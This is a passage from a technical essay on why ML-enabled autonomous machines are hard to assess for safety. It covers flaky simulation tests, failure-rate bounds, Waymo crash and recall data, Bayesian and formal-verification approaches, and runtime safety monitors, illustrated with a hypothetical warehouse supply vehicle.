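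Huai and colleagues collected 658 simulated collisions involving Apollo and reran each scenario nine times. Only 471 (72%) happened again in every rerun. In one scenario, the car hit a vehicle waiting at a traffic light while cutting in front of it, but this happened in only 4 of 20 runs. If the true collision rate in that scenario is 20%, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and ten tests have an 11% chance of all missing it.

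They then recorded the messages between modules, reconstructed the planning module's input, and ran that module alone on it. This reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions. Engineers can use such a replay to check whether a repair works, although it tests only the planning module.

Run-to-run variation therefore makes hazard analysis slower but not impossible. Engineers have to report how often a test fails instead of whether it failed. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) reports that when a failing test was cut down to the events that mattered, the shorter test often reproduced the failure more reliably than the original.

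A repeatable test can still give the wrong result. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping system failed on a road in two simulators but passed on the same road in a third. Ten passes in the third simulator would not show which simulator was closest to reality.

### Small changes with large effects

Suppose the supply vehicle's network gives every object a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a person, and the planner brakes for any score of at least 0.5. Someone standing in hazy light scores 0.501, and the vehicle brakes. A cloud passes, the score falls to 0.499, and the vehicle drives on. The network always gives the same image the same score, so repeating the test on the first image a thousand times would never reveal the problem.

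A small change in speed changes a vehicle's braking distance only slightly. If the vehicle travels at 10.1 m/s instead of 10, its braking distance grows from 10 metres to 10.2. A brake test at one speed is therefore good evidence of how the vehicle will brake at nearby speeds, but a correct detection in one image is much weaker evidence about similar images unless engineers also know how quickly the network's scores can change.

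Ordinary software also has thresholds, but a designer chooses them and writes them down. The interlock on the rotating blade cuts the power when the cover rises by 5 mm, so a tester can try 4.9 mm and 5.1 mm. In the neural network, the boundary between "person" and "no person" depends on the combined values of perhaps millions of pixels. Training determined where that boundary lies, and nobody knows exactly where that is.

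Testers can vary a scene and check whether the system still detects a person, but ten settings each for brightness, distance, angle, clothing, posture and background give a million possible images of that person. Engineers can test only a sample of these, so the statistical limits on testing apply. A safety monitor may not help either, because an output can change abruptly and still stay within the monitor's limits.

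Sensitivity can also turn harmless run-to-run variation into a hazard. A rounding difference does not change the decision when the score is 0.9, but it could when the score is 0.5, as it did for the two nearly tied words in the language model.

### No complete answer key

Even if a network is repeatable and insensitive to small changes, engineers might not be able to tell whether its output is correct. Testers can check its answer for an image that people have labelled, but a collection of labelled images doesn't contain a rule for the next one. For example, it may be unclear whether the supply vehicle should treat a shop mannequin, or someone sitting inside a parked van, as a person. The right answer depends on what the vehicle will do with it, and the people who labelled the images may never have considered the question.

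*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on a workshop of software verification and robotics researchers, describes the choice of method as a compromise, because rule-based decision-making is often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine learning usually works better on larger problems.

Engineers can avoid part of the difficulty by checking the whole vehicle instead of the network. A simulator has the true position of every object, so it can detect a collision without a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. The CARLA tests of Osikowicz and colleagues included rules against hitting pedestrians, running red lights and driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic. Such rules cover clear failures well but leave out much of what people expect from a good driver, such as slowing down near a child who might run into the road.

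In a hazard analysis, a thousand correct detections show that the system detected correctly in those thousand cases. They support a wider claim only to the extent that those cases represent the places where the vehicle will run.

### Old evidence after an update

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If nobody changes the weights, the network doesn't learn anything new on the road. But developers usually retrain a network when they find failures, and the new version may behave differently in situations unrelated to the repair. Bloomfield and colleagues treat change over time separately, with a template for arguing that the changes are adequate and that engineers made them correctly.

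An average can hide differences between versions. Suppose the supply vehicle's old network misses a person in 20 of 10,000 test images, and the new one does so in 15. If the old network also failed on only 5 of those 15, the new network fails on 10 images that the old one handled correctly. The new network is better overall, but an engineer who had judged one of those 10 situations safe would now be wrong.

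A model's behaviour can change without retraining. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give a different result on another graphics processor or with another version of the software. Engineers should therefore rerun the tests after replacing the vehicle's computer, even if the model's weights are identical.

Training can be made repeatable. LMSYS reports two separate training runs of a language model that produced identical curves. Repeatability lets developers see the effect of a change in the training data without random variation between runs. It can't keep test evidence from the old model valid after retraining, because new data is meant to change the model's behaviour. The two MK30 drones crashed at Pendleton after a software update, so successful flights with the earlier software provided little evidence about the fault that caused the crashes.

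### When other people react

The word "interactive" in the original premise refers to a different difficulty, which is that a vehicle's behaviour affects the people around it, and their responses affect what it does next. In one of the CARLA scenarios, a car in the next lane cut into the test vehicle's lane. In some runs the other car accelerated ahead first and caused a severe collision. In others it was still behind when it changed lanes, and the test vehicle recovered from a milder impact. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that small differences in the other car's path grew into these outcomes.

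The results from BeamNG also suggest that traffic amplifies small differences. With the same built-in driver, about 66% of lane-keeping tests were flaky on roads with other vehicles, compared with 1% on an empty single-lane road. The roads, the weather settings and the way of measuring lane-keeping also differed, and these differences could explain some or all of the gap.

People are harder to simulate than cars. In the tests by Amini and colleagues, pedestrians stood still on the pavement, so the tests did not measure how a person might respond to the vehicle. Recordings of real pedestrians don't react to changes in how the vehicle drives. Suppose a recorded pedestrian kept walking because the old software braked early. If the new software brakes later, a real person might jump back, but the recorded one keeps walking.

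People's reactions to a machine can also change over months. Warehouse workers who learn that the supply vehicle always stops may start to cross closer in front of it. The software would be unchanged, but the first day's tests would have involved more cautious people. Hazard analysis therefore needs a record of how people behaved in any test the system passed.

### Is a trained network deterministic after all?

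An engineer might object that the third premise is backwards. A trained network with frozen weights is a fixed mathematical function, whereas ordinary software that runs several programs at once can behave differently each time. If non-determinism were the problem, conventional software would be harder to assess than machine learning.

Much run-to-run variation comes from sources other than machine learning. In CARLA, the simple controller without a deep network had flaky rates of up to 16%, compared with 6% for the modular system that used several deep networks. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 identical simulations gave different results even without sensor noise, and attributes this to the timing of the programs and the solver in the motion controller. A lift dispatcher that Valle and colleagues studied varied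 because it uses a randomised search to assign lifts to passengers.

One exception is the driving system that uses a single network from sensors to controls, which had a flaky rate of up to 40%, although the study didn't isolate the cause. Another is a robot arm that Valle and colleagues tested. Its learned controller turns random noise into movements, so the movements vary by design. Engineers can make the noise repeatable by setting a seed during a test, but the result then covers only that seed.

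Freezing the weights does not fully solve any of the other four problems. It does nothing about sensitivity or the missing specification, the two most closely tied to machine learning, and it prevents change between versions only until the next update. It also has no effect on how other people react, but this difficulty would be just as great for a vehicle with conventional software. The workshop report similarly concedes that many of its challenges also affect conventional systems but matter more when a system makes decisions with little or no human oversight.

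A more accurate third premise would be:

*An autonomous machine's behaviour is hard to assess because a small change in its surroundings can change what it does, nobody has a complete specification of what it should do, updates can invalidate old evidence, and people and other machines react to it.*

This version leaves out run-to-run variation, which slows testing but can be measured and often removed by engineers. It also doesn't depend on whether the machine has an operator. For example, the supply vehicle's network would be just as hard to assess with a driver in the cab.

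## Why the rate of functional failures is hard to bound

Deterministic software can still fail at some rate per hour because its inputs arrive unpredictably. For example, a person may step in front of a vehicle on one journey but not on the next. A safety argument needs a bound on that rate, meaning a justified upper limit with a stated confidence. Establishing a bound for rare failures takes an enormous amount of testing.

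### Three divided by the number of hours

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). If λ were large, a long run without failures would be a remarkable piece of luck, so such a run is evidence that λ is small. For a 95% upper bound, engineers find the rate at which a failure-free run would have only a 5% chance:

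e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that the supply vehicle has at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100,000 hours, engineers need 3 / 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours without a failure. Ten vehicles that each run ten hours a day cover 36,500 hours a year, so the test takes about eight years. Stricter limits take proportionally longer:

| Upper limit (failures per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the ten vehicles |
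|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 820 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 82,000 years |

The 95% confidence level means that a vehicle with a failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour would complete 300,000 hours without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the vehicle's rate is below that limit. A vehicle with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. After one failure, the bound becomes about 4.7 / n, so the test must run to roughly 474,000 hours, provided engineers leave the fault alone. If they repair it, they change the software, and strictly the count restarts from zero.

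A human operator reduces the testing needed to show that the software is safe enough. If the operator independently catches nine out of ten dangerous errors, the software's error rate can be 10⁻⁴ and the vehicle as a whole will still reach 10⁻⁵. Testing ten vehicles for ten months can demonstrate that software rate. Without the operator, the same software has to reach 10⁻⁵ by itself, and demonstrating that with ten vehicles takes eight years.

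Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warned that the dependability required of critical software is often near or beyond what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that this warning was prompted by a requirement for some critical systems to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are fairly modest.

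Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Engineers still have reason to measure reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Dstl, argues that measuring it matters when engineers must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test. Ashmore shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but doubts that it is practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and an engineer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Ashmore's argument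 seems right for modest reliability targets. Ten months of testing is expensive but feasible, and it would reveal a failure rate of 10⁻³ within weeks.

### Updates, new roads and floods

The 3/n rule holds only if the software stays the same, the test conditions represent the conditions of use, and each hour is an independent trial. Recalls by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, show how each of these assumptions can fail.

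NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a failure introduced by a software update. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus with its red lights flashing could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. All 3,067 vehicles had the fault, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it but no collisions. The fleet had driven without this failure before the update, but those miles were not evidence about the new version.

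Driving in new places raises a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into closed freeway construction zones, some past ramp closure signs and others between the cones. City streets have roadworks too, but cars there rarely encounter them at freeway speed with a whole ramp closed. Experience from one kind of road supports a claim about another only if someone can argue that the relevant situations are alike.

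The same recall suggests that functional failures are not independent. It lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, five more on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. If 13 independent events fell at random over those 38 days, the chance of seven on the same day would be less than one in 100,000. The cars ran the same software and met similar closures, so the same error occurred in several of them. A thousand cars that drive past the same cones on the same night therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand separate encounters.

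Rare situations are harder to handle because a test may contain none of them. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed down but still drove into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The company then recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). A test of the ten supply vehicles could easily include no such event. The vehicles all share the weather of one site, so their 300,000 hours cover only about eight years of weather. A flood that happens once in 20 years on average has about a two-thirds chance of not occurring during the test. If it does occur, it could stop or submerge all ten vehicles on the same morning.

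A bound of 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence can look more precise than it is, because the 95% accounts only for chance in the test, not for the possibility that one of these conditions is false. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing down such doubts, which they call "defeaters", next to the claim and answering them one by one. One of their examples is insufficient test coverage. They describe combining statistical doubt with doubt about assumptions as very much a research topic, and expect that in many cases engineers will judge their confidence "adequate" without giving a figure.

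### Why physical parts are easier

Engineers rarely need 300,000 hours of testing to show that a tow hook is strong enough. In an invented example, they pull 20 of the supply vehicle's hooks until they break, and the hooks fail at an average of 50 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the heaviest load in service is 20 kilonewtons, it lies 12 standard deviations below the average strength. Twenty tests can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion, because nobody knows the shape of the distribution that far from the average. But the margin is so wide that the exact rate hardly matters, and an engineer who is still worried can use a thicker hook.

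Brake pads wear gradually, and a technician can tell from their thickness how close they are to failing. If new pads are 12 mm thick, lose 1 mm every 1,000 hours and need replacing at 4 mm, a technician who measures them every 500 hours will see them approaching that limit.

A neural network doesn't wear out, so its faults are present from the first day and don't grow in a way that engineers could measure. Engineers can test a hook at twice its normal load, but they have no comparable way to double the difficulty of recognizing a pedestrian. They can darken test images or add noise, but a network's output can change abruptly between similar images, so success on the harder images doesn't guarantee success on all the easier ones.

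Some physical hazards are also hard to bound. A speck of metal in a battery cell can cause a fire with no visible warning, and to show that fewer than one cell in a million has such a defect, a manufacturer would have to find none in about three million cells. Manufacturers do, however, make millions of cells to the same design. Some functional failures, such as late braking caused by thin brake pads, are easy to predict. A failure is easy to bound when it has a known mechanism that engineers can measure before it does harm, and this is true of physical hazards more often than of functional failures.

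### A missed frame and a missed person

Developers usually report how well a detector performs on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled images. Nobody can convert an accuracy of 99% into a hazard rate for the supply vehicle without knowing how the errors cluster.

Suppose the network processes ten images a second and misses a person in 1% of them. One missed frame hardly matters, because the vehicle travels only one metre before the next. After ten misses in a row, the vehicle has travelled for a second and covered ten metres without detecting the person. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, with the same low sun and dark coat. If the errors are fully correlated, the network detects the person in either all ten frames or none, and the chance of ten misses is 1%.

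Real detectors lie somewhere between. The table assumes that the chance of missing a frame depends only on whether the network missed the one before, that the vehicle has to stop for someone once every ten hours, and that ten misses in a row cause a collision:

| Chance of missing the next frame after a miss | Chance of ten misses in a row | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²¹ |
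| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1% | 10⁻³ |

All four detectors have the same 99% accuracy. The first two meet the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour, while the last one's failure rate is a hundred times too high. Engineers can't distinguish the detectors with a benchmark of separate photographs, because it contains no sequences. They can measure how misses cluster on video, but long runs of misses may be so rare that estimating their rate again takes many hours of data.

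A benchmark may also count the wrong things. A common scoring rule accepts a detection if the overlap between the predicted box and the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size just passes if it is a third of its width too far to one side. For a parked van two metres wide, that is an error of 67 centimetres, which could matter a great deal when a vehicle has little room to pass.

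### What 271 million miles establish

The most direct reply to the 3/n rule is to drive more. A fleet of 1,000 supply vehicles would cover 300,000 hours in 30 days instead of eight years. Waymo has done something close to this. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, weighted by where its cars actually drive:

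| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffers a serious injury or dies | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Anyone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

This is strong evidence about injuries. The rates imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three events in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of roughly 0.03 per million miles, still a seventh of the human rate. The reduction for all injuries depends partly on an adjustment for human crashes not reported to the police, but it would still be about 74% without that adjustment. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* used the same approach on an earlier 56.7 million miles.

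The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside group funded by insurers, reached a similar result in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only the 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. The institute couldn't calculate rates for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

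Part of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people on board. Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty between passengers, and even with a passenger there is no driver who could be hurt. This is an example of Bloomfield and colleagues' first premise. But it probably explains only a small part of the difference because, as Waymo points out, airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

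The comparison has other limits. It pools every software release and covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway construction zones. Analysts mentioned in Quartz (2026) add that the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between an expected count and an observed one, and it assumes at least one injured person per crash.

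Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, the distance needed if there are no deaths. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so its record must also include deaths it didn't cause. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car struck a man in Dallas and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas isn't one of the five areas and the crash came after the June cut-off, but a single death of this kind within the data would raise the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

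A low rate of serious injuries makes a low rate of deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. But the few serious crashes a system does have could still be unusually deadly. Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

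The choice of comparison can reverse the result. A report by Impact NYC concluded that Waymo's cars have significantly more crashes with a serious injury or death than New York's existing for-hire cars. Miller, who quotes the report in the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the claim is wrong. For it to be true on Waymo's own count, for-hire cars would need to have fewer than about 1.1 such crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the national rate for deaths alone. The two counts probably included different crashes.

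The fleet's mileage is growing quickly. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles up to March, so the fleet added about 50 million in three months. At that pace it would pass 435 million miles in the spring of 2027. But bounding the rate for a single software release is much harder. The release with the school bus fault was in use for about 11 weeks before the repair began. Even at the 2026 pace, the fleet would drive only about 42 million miles in that time. That could show only that the death rate is below about 7 per 100 million miles, a limit more than six times the human rate.

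Fleet data also arrives after the public has taken the risk. Waymo says it uses a separate safety case to decide before deployment whether a release is safe enough, then uses the crash data to check that process. A company with ten supply vehicles has to make the same decision without a large fleet's data to check its process.

### Starting from an earlier belief

The 3/n rule is based only on test results, while Bayesian methods also use what engineers knew before the test. Engineers start with a prior, which is their belief about the failure rate before testing, and update it as failure-free hours accumulate. If the prior is too optimistic, the estimated failure rate can be too low.

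Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this danger by asking for very little. Suppose the engineers say only that they are 80% confident that the vehicle has no fault of the relevant kind, so its failure rate is zero. They say nothing about the other 20%. The method then picks the least favourable possibility consistent with that statement, which is that the remaining 20% sits just above the limit b, where a bad vehicle is most likely to survive the test. If θ is the initial confidence, the confidence after n failure-free hours that the rate is at most b is:

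θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−bn))

With b = 10⁻⁵ per hour, reaching 95% confidence takes this many hours:

| Initial confidence that the rate is zero | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 514,000 |
| 50% | 294,000 |
| 80% | 156,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |

Engineers who begin 50% confident gain almost nothing over the simple rule, while those who begin 90% confident cut the test from eight years to two. But in that case most of the final confidence comes from the initial belief, which someone has to justify.

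For a small piece of conventional software, a careful design process and a review of every line might justify high initial confidence that the failure rate is zero. For a neural network that detects people, a rate of zero is hardly credible, because every such network sometimes misses someone. Engineers could claim instead that its rate is at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. With 80% initial confidence in that claim, the test takes about 173,000 hours. But the claim is ten times stricter than the one they want to prove, and they would need other evidence to support it.

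Developers who release updates every few weeks have to rely on the record of earlier versions to bound a new version's failure rate. That record supports the new version only to the extent that the changes are unlikely to have made anything worse. Waymo's school bus fault shows that a change to one function can trigger bad behaviour in another, unchanged function.

### Searching for failures in simulation

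Engineers don't have to wait for dangerous situations to happen. They can look for them in a simulator. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, describe a method that looks for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. It keeps two collections, one of driving scenarios and one of ways in which a machine-learning component might behave, such as a detector losing sight of the car ahead for several frames. It then repeats these steps:

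1. Pair scenarios with behaviours and simulate each pair.
2. Measure how badly the vehicle breaks a safety rule, such as staying at least 1.5 metres behind the vehicle in front.
3. Keep the pairs closest to the boundary.
4. Recombine and alter them to produce new candidates.

There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method splits the problem in two to make it manageable. In tests with an open-source driving system in the CARLA simulator, it found more distinct stretches of the boundary than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm. The boundary is probabilistic because pedestrians in CARLA move at random and similar inputs can lead to very different outputs. Sharifi and colleagues therefore estimate how likely a violation is in each region and don't label any region completely safe.

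This search finds problems much faster than driving around, but it doesn't yield a failure rate because it concentrates on situations where failures are likely. Suppose that in simulation the supply vehicle fails half the time when the sun is low and a person is less than 15 metres ahead. If that combination arises once in 1,000 hours, it contributes 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, 50 times the target. If it arises once in a million hours, it contributes 5 × 10⁻⁷ and hardly matters. The simulator can't supply these frequencies, so they have to come from records of the real site, which are scarce for the rare situations that matter.

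A bound would also require a limit on the regions that the search missed, and evidence that the simulator's sun affects the network as the real sun does. Search is therefore better at refuting a claim of safety than at supporting one, since a single reproducible collision can disprove the claim. Engineers who learn from such a collision that low sun is a problem can also measure how often it occurs and test the vehicle on the track at those times.

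### What a proof needs

In formal verification, engineers write a precise statement about a program and prove mathematically that it holds for every permitted input, usually with software that checks each step. They then do not have to count failure-free hours for that property.

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving software correct was labour. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which reduces this labour. Engineers can prove, for example, that a program never crashes with a memory error, whatever input it receives. Such an error in a flight computer or a brake controller can be a functional hazard, so these proofs could remove a class of causes from machines with no operator.

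The supply vehicle's planner could benefit too. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s². Engineers could try to prove that, for every possible list of obstacles, the planner never chooses a speed v at which the vehicle would need more than the distance d to the nearest obstacle on its path:

0.1v + v² / 10 ≤ d

At 10 m/s, the nearest obstacle would have to be at least 11 metres away. The proof would hold for any number of lists. It would still depend on the brakes achieving 5 m/s², which they might not do on wet grass, and on the list containing every real obstacle. If the network leaves a person off the list, the planner can satisfy the theorem and still drive into that person.

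To close the gap, engineers would have to prove that the network reports a person whenever there is one in the image. The proof would need a mathematical rule that separates pixel arrays that show a person from those that don't. No one has such a rule, which is why developers train a network on examples. A complete rule that a computer could apply would itself be a detector, and the vehicle could use it instead of the network.

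Making proofs easier to produce helps engineers verify narrower statements about perception that they can write down, but it doesn't supply the missing rule. For example, they might prove that no change in brightness of up to 2% makes the network miss the person in a particular photograph. They could repeat this for thousands of other photographs, but the proofs wouldn't cover a person in a pose, a coat or a light that none of the photographs resembles.

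## Monitors and fallback actions inside the machine

If engineers cannot verify a neural network by proof or testing well enough to rely on it, they can add a simpler component that checks it. The network proposes an action, such as driving on at 10 m/s. A safety monitor checks the proposal, and if it detects a problem, a recovery function carries out a fallback action, such as braking. Bloomfield and colleagues include this arrangement among their templates because it shrinks the part of the system that engineers have to trust highly. Nuclear power stations have similar protection systems, and trading venues use similar processes against extreme price movements.

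A monitor can range from a simple comparison of two distance readings to an elaborate set of equations for safe driving. In their main example, Bloomfield and colleagues allow machine learning in the sensor but not in the monitor or the recovery function. Engineers need more confidence in those parts, and a learned monitor could be as hard to verify as the network it checks.

### When a monitor is feasible

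Bloomfield and colleagues set two conditions:

1. Engineers can define an operating envelope, a region in which the machine is both safe and useful, in terms that are easier to assure than the network itself.
2. The monitor can detect that the machine is leaving this envelope, and the recovery function can act on it.

For the supply vehicle, the best of three possible rules is "always be able to stop before the nearest solid object on the path". The monitor needs only a speed and a distance to check this rule, which works whether the object is a person or a crate. "Never exceed 10 m/s" is also easy to define and check, but a vehicle within that limit can still kill someone. "Never drive towards a person" would be safe, but the monitor would have to recognise people, which is the task that made the network hard to assure. The drawback of the stopping rule is that a distance sensor may register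 tall grass as a solid object on the grassy part of the route, and the vehicle would be useless if it stopped for every tuft.

### How far ahead the monitor must detect obstacles

The rule about stopping sets a minimum range for the monitor's sensor. If the vehicle travels at speed v, takes t seconds to begin braking and then slows at rate a, it needs a distance of:

d = vt + v² / (2a)

Suppose the delay is 0.5 seconds, which covers the sensor reading, the check and the time the brakes take to act. The supply vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry surface, and perhaps half that on wet grass:

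| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance, dry | Total, dry | Total, wet grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 25 m |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m | 7.5 m |

The monitor must detect stationary obstacles at least 15 metres away at top speed, but only 5 metres away at half that speed. Someone walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s covers nearly 4 metres in the 2.5 seconds the vehicle takes to stop from top speed, which increases the required range to about 19 metres.

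Engineers can also work out the maximum speed from the sensor's range. A cheap sensor with a range of 8 metres limits the vehicle to just under 6.8 m/s on a dry surface. If the monitor waits for two more readings, a tenth of a second apart, to rule out a false alarm, the vehicle needs another 2 metres at top speed. A pressure-sensitive bumper has no range, so it can make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

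### Environment, health and behaviour guards

A monitor may contain several checks, which Bloomfield and colleagues call guards. They describe three types:

| Guard | What it checks | Example in the supply vehicle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions are ones in which the network performs poorly | A light sensor detects glare from low sun | An unfamiliar object in ordinary light |
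| Health | Whether the network's internal state suggests a problem | Small changes to an image change the network's answer | A wrong answer that is stable |
| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within known limits | The planner requests 10 m/s where the limit is 5 | A permitted speed chosen from a wrong list of obstacles |

An environment guard is simple to build when the difference is large, as with a photocell that keeps a drone from flying in bad light. Subtle differences are harder. One technique trains the network to give a confidence value c, between 0 and 1, along with each prediction P. During training, the software replaces the prediction with a mixture of P and the correct answer T:

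cP + (1 − c)T

Suppose a person is present, so T is 1, but the network's score is only 0.2. With c = 1, the mixture is still 0.2. With c = 0.5, it rises to 0.6, which is closer to the correct answer. A penalty for low values of c keeps the network from lowering c every time, so training tends to produce low confidence mainly where the prediction is likely to be wrong. But a c of 0.9 does not mean that the network is right nine times in ten, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

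A health guard can test how stable an answer is. The software makes, say, 100 altered copies of an image, changing the features that influence the answer most. If 60 copies produce the same answer as the original, the confidence is 0.6. This could catch the person in hazy light whose score was barely above the threshold for braking. It would not reliably catch an object unlike anything in the training data, because every copy might produce the same wrong answer. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise against using the technique as an environment guard. The test also takes computing power. At 0.1 seconds per image, processing the copies one after another would take 10 seconds, in which the vehicle could travel 100 metres.

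Behaviour guards work best when the permitted range is already known. The steering limit on the German protective vehicle, for example, needed no information about the road. But the right limit often depends on the situation. A speed that is safe on a dry track may be too fast in heavy rain, so a behaviour guard for speed may need to work with an environment guard.

### Matching an operator who misses one error in ten

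The fault tree for the supply vehicle assumed that the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. With an operator who misses one error in ten, the collision rate was 10⁻⁵ per hour. To keep that rate, a monitor that replaces the operator must catch nine in ten dangerous errors, and the vehicle must stop in time whenever the monitor catches one.

That figure is hard to reach if the monitor and the network share a sensor. When low sun washes out the camera image, a monitor that uses the same image fails at the same moment as the network. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of dangerous errors in general but none of those with such a shared cause:

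| Dangerous errors with a shared cause | Dangerous errors caught | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% | 90% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 86% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30% | 67% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

If more than 10% of dangerous errors have a shared cause, the monitor can't match the operator even if it catches every other error. Improving the monitor's software can't fix this, so the engineers need a different sensor, such as radar, that low sun doesn't affect.

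Adding sensors of the same kind helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But if all five miss people in wheelchairs because their training data lacked them, and these people make up 2% of those on the route, the vote misses about 2.8% of people instead of 0.9%. Rain is less of a problem for the vote because it tends to cause different errors in different sensors, and those errors show up as disagreement.

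Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, apply the same reasoning to ships. They use a classification from the IEC's technical report on AI in functional safety. Class 1 covers AI that engineers can assure with existing standards, and class 2 covers AI that needs additional methods. For class 3, which includes systems that keep learning while in use, no known method reduces the risk enough. Barker and colleagues advise against using class 3 AI alone for a safety function. They suggest having a simpler system check its decisions, and having the ship fall back to a shutdown or a more limited mode if the AI behaves unexpectedly. They place their example, a collision avoidance system that finds objects in camera images with a neural network, in class 2, partly because the network doesn't learn at sea and partly because other inputs, such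 as radar, provide redundancy.

Engineers also have to show that the monitor works as well as they think. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of dangerous errors, they need to see it catch 29 in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If a dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 hours, 29 errors take about 290,000 hours to occur, almost as long as the 300,000 hours needed to test the whole vehicle directly.

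The test becomes practical if engineers create the errors themselves. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes experiments on a robot for grasping space debris. The robot's monitors detected faults that engineers had injected, and the experiments also revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. For the supply vehicle, engineers could delete people from the network's list of obstacles and count how often the monitor still stopped the vehicle. The count would fairly estimate the monitor's coverage only if the deletions resembled the network's real failures. Deleting people at random on a clear day would greatly overstate how well a monitor that shares the network's camera works in low sun.

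### Wrong outputs within the limits

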